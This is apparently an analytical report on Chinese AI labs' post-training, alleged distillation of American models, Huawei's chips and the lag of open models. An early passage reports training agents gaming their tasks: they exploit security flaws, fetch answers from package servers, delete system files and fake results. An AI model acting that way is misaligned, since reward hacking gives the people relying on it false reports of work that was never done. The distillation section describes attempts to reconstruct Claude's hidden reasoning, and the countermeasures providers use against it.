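4. An inspecting agent reads the attempts and looks for errors, unfair tests and ways to cheat.
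5. A repair agent fixes any faults and adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and the task goes through checking again.

The projects come from popular public code repositories and from work sessions that DeepSeek's employees and partners supplied. For office work, DeepSeek built imitations of common business software and recreated situations where its model had failed.

The agents work in sandboxes, isolated computers that they can damage without affecting other systems. DeepSeek ran hundreds of thousands at once for V4 and millions for V4.1-Flash. Moonshot created 51,219,741 while training and testing K3. These sandboxes run on ordinary processors, which the limits on AI chips do not cover, though the model that controls them still needs AI chips. In Moonshot's system, the model's computation can account for 98% of a sandbox's lifetime, so the software pauses the sandbox while the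 model computes and restarts it in about 50 milliseconds.

Agents often try to score well without doing the task. DeepSeek's agents exploited newly published security flaws and found answers on the servers that supply software packages. Some deleted system files, and DeepSeek counted the resulting crashes as failures. Moonshot gives a web project a score of zero if it doesn't build or if the agent has faked the result.

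DeepSeek credits "essentially all" of its gains in V4.1-Flash's post-training to data and environments that were larger, more varied and easier to check. It kept the training algorithms it had used for V4, so new algorithms can't explain the improvement. But V4.1-Flash also has a new base model, and its scores on coding tests kept rising as DeepSeek ran more reinforcement learning. The claim is best read as comparing better data with better algorithms, and it leaves open how much the extra compute contributed.

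Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a cleaner test of scale because it kept its predecessor's base model and got far more reinforcement learning. Its improvement must therefore have come from post-training. The same is true of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

Reinforcement learning consists largely of having the model generate attempts, so it also benefits from smaller caches and more efficient attention. This is partly how Moonshot kept its experiments with million-token texts to a few hundred chips. A lab that can't get the chips for a larger pre-training run can still use reinforcement learning to improve the model it has.

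### What OpenAI and Anthropic have alleged

In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. It repeated the accusation to American lawmakers in February 2026. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that in September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

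Anthropic has given the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June the company accused Alibaba in a letter to lawmakers (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). When Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, it named seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, and attributed a much larger number of exchanges to Alibaba, according to the news outlet WDEZ.

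| Lab | Published | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Abilities for its Qwen models |
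| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million, May to July | Abilities for its Qwen models |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping dates, so they should not be added together.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek traffic to individual researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. These details make it fairly likely that people at the labs were collecting Claude's outputs, but they don't show how much of the material went into a released model. Anthropic also competes with the labs and supports export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

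The US government made a stronger claim in September 2026, when three security and law enforcement agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

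Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the public record. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3, but at least three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, were released after both DeepSeek models. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available before R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but the full list can't apply to the original versions, which made DeepSeek famous.

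### Ordinary use and breach of terms

Distillation is a standard technique. Labs distil their own models to make smaller ones, and anyone may train on an open model's outputs if its licence allows. The NSA, CISA and FBI's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Web pages also contain many answers that people copied from ChatGPT, so a lab that trains on recent web text will pick up some of them unintentionally.

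The dispute is mainly about deliberate collection from closed services. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese lab that gathers millions of Claude's answers for training breaks both of Anthropic's rules, while a Chinese programmer who uses Claude to fix a bug breaks only the access rule. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude for its own programming as well as for distillation, so not every exchange between a lab's staff and Claude is training data.

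It is unclear who, if anyone, owns the copyright in text that a model wrote, so breaching a lab's terms of use is not necessarily theft of intellectual property, the phrase some US officials have used.

### Replies from China

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer during the peer review of the R1 paper for *Nature*. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained V3's base model on web pages containing many OpenAI-generated answers, but said they had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pre-training.

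The labs have said less about the 2026 allegations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

China's commerce ministry replied to the September advisory on the labs' behalf, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The fact that American labs distil their own models does not rebut the charge of breaking another company's terms. Several outside researchers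 quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, were also sceptical, pointing to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled K3.

### What tests of similarity can show

Outsiders can compare a suspect model's outputs with those of its supposed teacher. In 2025 the text-analysis company Copyleaks trained software to recognise the writing styles of several models, and the software classified 74.2% of R1's texts as OpenAI's. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's text influenced R1, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek deliberately distilled OpenAI's models. Training on web pages containing many ChatGPT answers, which DeepSeek admits doing, could have the same effect.

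Models also sometimes claim to be ChatGPT or Claude. This is weaker evidence, partly for the same reason and partly because a model could learn to call itself Claude without being trained on any of Claude's answers. DeepSeek and Moonshot both run reinforcement learning on their own models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, whose standard instructions tell the model that it is Claude Code.

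Uneven abilities are another possible sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested it as a possible explanation for K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics. But a lab that had spent most of its reinforcement learning on coding and office work could also get those results.

A hidden mark in the teacher's text would give much better evidence. A provider can slightly favour certain words according to a secret key, then check whether another model favours the same ones. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) shows that this can be detected with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark. Open weights make the test easier because the provider can measure a suspect model's exact probabilities.

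### Hidden reasoning and other countermeasures

A reasoning model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for training another model, because it shows how the model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google and Anthropic also switched to summaries in 2025.

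Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such text may differ from the original reasoning and still be useful for training. A lab can also use a closed model to invent tasks or grade answers, neither of which requires seeing its reasoning. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

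Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some kinds of account more strictly and shares information with other companies. The US agencies recommend subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers, though this could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected. Uren doubts that American action will achieve much, because many ordinary users in China also pay for unofficial access, and the market that serves them is profitable. Uren argues that temporary export controls on Anthropic's strongest models in 2026 probably did stop distillation, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models.

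### How much distillation could explain

Distillation can't explain much of the labs' engineering. Claude's answers contain no instructions for DeepSeek's compressed attention or Moonshot's method of balancing experts, and anyone can inspect those designs in the published models. Distillation also explains R1-Zero poorly, because that model learned by having its attempts scored, while OpenAI was hiding o1's reasoning. Other groups soon reproduced the basic effect of this training with small open models.

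The alleged exchanges would supply far less text than pre-training does. If each reply had 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 alleged exchanges would total 0.3 billion tokens, or 0.002% of V3's training text. Even Alibaba's 151 million would total about 300 billion tokens, roughly 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Flash.

The alleged exchanges with other labs' models are numerous by the standards of post-training, and DeepSeek's results show how much a small set of good examples can do. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead gave the same base model extensive reinforcement learning. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about four times as many as the examples DeepSeek used. The comparison isn't exact, because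 the Qwen model had R1's complete reasoning to learn from and was much smaller than R1.

A model trained only to imitate another also rarely outperforms it. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output, yet by Moonshot's figures K3 beat Fable 5 by 42.0% to 35.0% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding jobs. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 only around the start of July 2026, after the temporary controls ended, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could hardly have used Fable 5's output before the very end of post-training unless it had collected that output before the controls began.

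The agencies' description of distillation as the "core" of the labs' work therefore goes beyond the published evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither their advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Distillation probably helped most with agentic coding and tool use, which Anthropic says both Moonshot and MiniMax targeted, and it may have saved the labs months of work on tasks and graders. The labs have also invested most in their own reinforcement learning in those areas. Separating the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning would require training the same base model with and without the closed models' outputs, which only the labs could do.

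## Can Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's?

Huawei's Ascend chips already replace some of Nvidia's for running DeepSeek's models, and several groups have used them for post-training. Pre-training on these chips is harder. Huawei has pre-trained its own large models on them, but DeepSeek tried to train on them in 2025 and failed. DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

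### Why pre-training is harder than serving

A lab serves a model by running many separate copies of it, so if a chip fails, one copy stops and the others keep running. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips update the same weights. They have to combine their updates after every batch before any can start the next, so one slow or broken chip delays all the others.

Errors also do more damage in training than in serving, where a small miscalculation may spoil one answer. In training, it changes the weights, and every later step builds on the result. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because the router either picks an expert or doesn't. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, scores of 0.601 and 0.602 both round to 0.6016, so the difference between the two experts is lost. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traced most of the sudden jumps in its model's loss to low precision and extreme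 activations, and moved the router to 32-bit numbers.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because one program usually writes the attempts and another trains on them. If the programs round numbers differently, they may send the same token to different experts. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports two mismatches between these programs when running DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 64 Ascend 910C chips. The programs limited large activations differently and stored the router's biases at different precisions. Fixing both stopped the training from collapsing.

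Engineers need time to learn any new chip. *SIGMA* (2025) reports a 75-day training run on 2,048 accelerators of an immature type. Engineers spent 12 weeks raising the share of the chips' peak speed in use from 10% to 21%. DeepSeek had reached 39% with V3 on the familiar H800. Nvidia's newest chips can cause trouble too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes software failures on an early B200 cluster. Its training speed fell 22% when it grew from 16 machines to 60, and recovered only after further tuning.

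### How the chips compare

The table gives the manufacturers' figures for the best version of each chip. Computing speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and link speeds include traffic in both directions.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit (FP8) speed | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | no FP8 | 128 | 3,200 | about 800 |
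| Ascend 950PR | 486 | 919 | 128 | 1,600 | about 2,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 1,034 | 144 | 4,000 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | up to 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The 950DT has about as much memory as the H200 and half its calculating speed. It has half the B200's memory speed and less than a quarter of its calculating speed. This balance suits serving models better than training them, because serving depends more on memory speed.

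The 910C is faster than either 950 at 16-bit arithmetic, but it can't do FP8, the format DeepSeek trains in. DeepSeek has run its models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit integers, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor with different memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is probably closer to the cheaper kind used in phones and laptops than to true high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage when a model processes the prompt, where slow memory matters less. Domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* cites a Reuters report that the 950PR significantly outperforms the H20. That should be true for prefill, since the 950PR calculates three times as fast. The H20 should still be better at generating text, because its memory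 is two and a half times as fast.

Many of Huawei's chips fall short of the best versions. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR with 28 of the design's 36 matrix cores working. They explain that many processors and memory stacks have defects or run below the target speed when they leave the factory. Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory.

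Cunningham modeled whole systems and estimated that one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to about three Huawei 950DTs for serving and eight to ten for training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip. That ratio is reasonable for serving but greatly overstates the performance of Huawei's chips in pre-training.

### Connecting more chips

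Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by joining more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips so closely that they work much like one machine, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 rack has 72 chips. Huawei's system performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, against 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's, but it uses 2.6 times as much energy per operation (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*).

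The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed for up to 8,192 950DTs. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Epoch AI points out that Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so distant chips in the SuperPoD have to share connections. The link speed Huawei gives for the 950DT is how fast a chip can put data onto the network, but data going to the far side of the system may travel more slowly.

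Mixture-of-experts models put a heavy load on these links. Sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results both take longer as the experts are spread over more chips. The table compares tests of the 910C by SGLang, an open-source project for running models, with DeepSeek's tests of the 950, as Huxiu reported them.

| Chip | Chips sharing the experts | Sending tokens (GB/s per chip) | Collecting results (GB/s per chip) |
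|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 8 | 146 | 125 |
| 910C | 32 | 102 | 95 |
| 950 | 8 | 375 | 347 |
| 950 | 128 | about 320 | 278 |

On the 910C, sending data slows by 30% as the number of chips grows from 8 to 32. On the 950, going from 8 chips to 128 slows sending data by only about 15% and collecting it by about 20%. DeepSeek attributes part of the slowdown to chips fetching data from one another's memory while that memory is also being used for calculations.

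Even in a group of 128, Huawei's 950 chips move tokens several times faster than the 50 GB/s network that connected the H800 machines DeepSeek used to train V3. But DeepSeek ran the tests on trial firmware, and the commercial version may be slower. Pre-training would also need tens of thousands of chips, far more than one group of 128.

### Failures in a large cluster

Huawei says that a cluster of 1,000 of its chips runs for 300 hours on average between failures, according to Huxiu. If chips fail independently, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to their number:

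300 hours × 1,000 ÷ 16,000 = 18.75 hours

A cluster of 16,000 chips would therefore fail about every 19 hours, or 77 times in 60 days of running. After each failure, engineers or software must isolate the faulty machine and restart training from the last saved copy of the model. Suppose the software saves a copy every two hours and a restart takes one hour. Each failure then wastes two hours on average, one of lost work and one of waiting, and the cluster loses about a tenth of its time. With 1,000 chips, it would lose less than 1%.

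Huawei's figure wouldn't put it behind Nvidia. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Huawei's figure would be six times better, so it may count fewer kinds of failure or come from favourable conditions. The larger difference is in recovering from failures, where Nvidia's customers have years of experience and well-tested tools.

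### Huawei's software

AI software uses thousands of small programs, called kernels, to carry out each operation on a particular chip. For years, Nvidia's CUDA platform has had well-tuned kernels for almost every operation. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and has many more gaps.

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes trying to serve V4-Flash, and a version of it that reads images, on 16 older Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to apply 12 patches to Huawei's add-on for the serving program vLLM and turn off several features that would have made serving faster. One bug silently corrupted the model's internal data, and the chips sometimes crashed under heavy load. The image-reading version eventually matched its reference scores.

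Huawei's own engineers have had fewer problems with standard setups. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software could run DeepSeek V4 well on the day of its release in April 2026. AMD's chips at first generated only one or two tokens per second for each user. Huawei had worked closely with DeepSeek before the release, while Yu was combining features that few people had tested together on Ascend.

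DeepSeek has since written much of the missing software itself. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of its main kernel libraries, including DeepGEMM for multiplying matrices, FlashMLA for attention and DeepEP for moving tokens between experts. It also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing new kernels. These tools are useful for both serving and training. Shan and Patel describe the relationship between Huawei and DeepSeek as an exchange in which Huawei gets a leading lab to show that its chips work and DeepSeek gets hardware it can buy.

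### What labs have done on Chinese chips

| Date | Developer | Model and chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE, about 6,000 Ascend chips | Pre-training |
| By August 2025 | DeepSeek | Planned successor to R1, Ascend | Training, failed |
| January 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-Image, Ascend | Further training of an existing model |
| From April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4, Ascend | Serving |
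| June 2026 | Meituan | LongCat 2.0, over 50,000 Chinese chips | Pre-training |
| June 2026 | Huawei and Shenzhen institutes | V4-Pro, at least 1,000 910Cs | Post-training |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | V4-Flash, 910C | Post-training |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, Ascend 950 | Serving |

**Pre-training.** *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model at 30% of its Ascend chips' peak speed, and that the model performed comparably to R1. Huxiu cites a later figure of 41% for a model of the same size on a larger Ascend cluster. Huawei has a strong incentive to make its chips look good. The result shows that pre-training on Ascend is possible, but an outside lab, whose engineers know the chips less well, could find it much harder.

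Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success, but DeepSeek failed to train its next model on them and delayed the model, Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* for the Financial Times. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful run and went back to Nvidia.

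The best evidence from an outside company is LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. That takes about 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro's pre-training. Meituan said it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model during training.

Meituan did not name the chips, but it said they had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and both 950s. Cunningham thinks they were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar from another Chinese maker. He estimates that the run took 41 million chip-hours. H800s working at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3 would have needed about 8 million. LongCat scores well below the leading models, so the run doesn't show that a lab could match those models on these chips.

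Zhipu's image generator, GLM-Image, is weaker evidence. Zhipu said it trained the model entirely on Ascend chips, but the main part of the model started from the weights of an earlier GLM language model.

**Post-training.** Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the June work on V4-Pro updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek was not part of the team. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* describes using worked examples and reinforcement learning to teach V4-Flash to solve planning and scheduling problems. The model's accuracy on the institute's own test rose from 38.3% to 50.9%, about six points above GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The gain is in a narrow field, but it shows that reinforcement learning on Ascend can work well.

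It's unclear whether DeepSeek used Ascend chips to train V4. Reuters reported that they did part of the training, but Huawei did not specify a stage in its statement. The chips could plausibly have been used for reinforcement learning, since most of that work is the same as serving a model.

DeepSeek has run part of its service on Huawei chips since V4 came out. Liang reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 of them. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most users chose V4-Flash, while demand for DeepSeek's paid services was about 3 to 10 trillion. If those estimates are right, DeepSeek could have served all its paying users without Nvidia's chips.

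In early December 2026, DeepSeek published the DeepInfer code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). During two hours of real use, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens per second. The average prompt had 98,000 tokens, but most were already in the cache, so the short wait is not a good measure of how fast the chips read new text. The writing speed is a better measure of the chips' performance, and it is fast enough for almost any use.

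### DeepSeek's plan to pre-train on the 950DT

Reports on whether DeepSeek will train models on Huawei's chips changed between September and November 2026. In September, TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek wanted 160,000 950DT chips for its new data centre to serve models and had no plans to train on them. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek would start pre-training on the 950DT as early as the end of 2026, according to Huxiu. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) identified the model as V5, and Li (2026) reported that the full training was targeted for 2027.

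These reports may describe different stages of one plan. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang told investors to expect the first training chips from the fourth quarter of 2026. DeepSeek could begin small trials then and use most of the later deliveries for serving models to users. Huxiu reported that the company calls the plan its biggest gamble and does not expect the full results to be clear until 2028.

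Huawei's hardware should be fast enough. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 depending on how well they run. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would take about five days. But the final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's compute, so DeepSeek would need a large cluster for many months.

DeepSeek has better chips, better software and more experience with Ascend than it had in 2025, but there is still little public evidence of pre-training on the Ascend 950. Huxiu describes a trial in which Huawei's developer community trained a model of V4-Flash's size, but the community did not publish how many chips it used or what share of their peak speed it reached. For a model of V4-Pro's size, the community published only an analysis of how to divide the work among chips.

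### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, each several times as powerful. In total, Huawei's chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's would have that of about 23 million.

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
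|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-speed memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The total is more than three times the 250,000 H100-equivalents implied by IFP's estimate for all Chinese chipmakers, so forecasts of Chinese output are very uncertain. Epoch AI's figure includes many chips that use foreign parts or don't need HBM.

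The 950DT, the version meant for training, is the scarcest. DeepSeek's planned order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate of the 2026 supply, though Huawei would deliver it over at least 18 months. Other labs would have to compete for the rest.

The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, which is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. CXMT may increase its HBM production from 30,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even then, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could use Chinese HBM to make only the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s a year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

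Making the processors is difficult too. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can with its best process. Huawei made the 950's two processor dies 40% smaller than the 910C's, probably because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

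Huawei says its next training chip, the 960DT, will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. According to its roadmap, the chip will be twice as fast as the 950. That would still be less than half the speed of Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024.

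## How far behind are the models, and have the controls slowed them?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about as well as the best publicly available closed model had three months earlier. Tests that the labs could not prepare for mostly suggest a longer lag of six to ten months. The controls have very probably slowed the Chinese labs, but it is hard to say by how much, because the labs also have less money than their American rivals and have obtained many restricted chips.

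### Months until an open model catches up

One way to measure an open model's lag is to count back from the day its weights were released to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to stay comparable over time.

| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
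|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

A model's lag grows by a day every day after its release, so release-day figures show the lag at its smallest. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. K3 was 194 days behind on the day before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, although other open models had passed it by then.

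The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before it published the weights. Measured to that earlier date, which better reflects the lab's progress, the lag was 52 days. American labs do not always release their strongest models, so the lag behind what they have built could be longer.

Epoch AI avoids the release-day problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient on open models, which need to beat the closed model in only 5% of simulated re-scorings. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months.

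Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows why the rule matters so much. Its central estimate was 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its uncertainty range was 148 to 159, so the generous rule would probably count it as level with Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that open models lagged by three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It also found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The lag for open models is probably shorter partly because Meta, an American company, made many of the best ones in the early years.

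### Points on a merged index

A merged index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can measure the gap in points. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed model led the best open one by an average of 8 points in the first five months of 2026. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

This is nearly twice the headline lag of four months, though both figures come from the same index.

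Scores on Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index are harder to compare over time because the tests change. Kimi K3 scored 57 at its release in July 2026 and ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). By October its score was 44, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests in the meantime. Its September update, for instance, dropped a science test that leading models had nearly mastered and added long office projects.

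| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best open model | Closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Early version 4 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| October | 4.3.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
| 17 November | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 46 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | about 16 |

*Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the April scores, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also from Artificial Analysis, gives the first October score for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights when either October comparison was made. In November, the gap to the leader was larger than 16 points because Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

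The gap grew from 3 points to 12 entirely because the tests changed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, K3.1 Pro lost nine points and Opus 5.5 lost none.

### Tests with private questions

Version 5 takes 60% of its score from tests with private questions or answers. A lab can prepare a model for a public test by training it on similar tasks, and the answers can also get into its training data. If Chinese labs do more of this than American ones, public tests will make the lag look shorter than it is.

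*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 results on 17 benchmarks, found open models roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on an average of only six or seven results per benchmark. Epoch AI also warns that its own four-month estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

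For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, the estimates range from about two months to eight.

| Basis for the estimate | Lag of V4-Pro |
|---|---|
| Same Intelligence Index score as Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's estimate from standard reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek's internal test of agents | about 5 to 7 months |
| US government tests | about 8 months |

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which charts open models over time. DeepSeek's own estimate in *DeepSeek-V4* is three to six months, but it covers only reasoning, where the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal test, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about seven months old, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, then about five months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the longest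 estimate, from a US government testing centre that used some private tests.

Private tests can mislead too. They usually cover few tasks, outsiders can't check the questions, and the results depend heavily on the subject. *Kimi K3* reports that K3 scored 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office projects, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. If the scores work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons with K3. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

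K3's results varied widely by subject. It came first in a ranking of web interface code based on people's preferences, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to The Decoder. Some American models solved close to 90%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity and by about seven months in a test of reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly.

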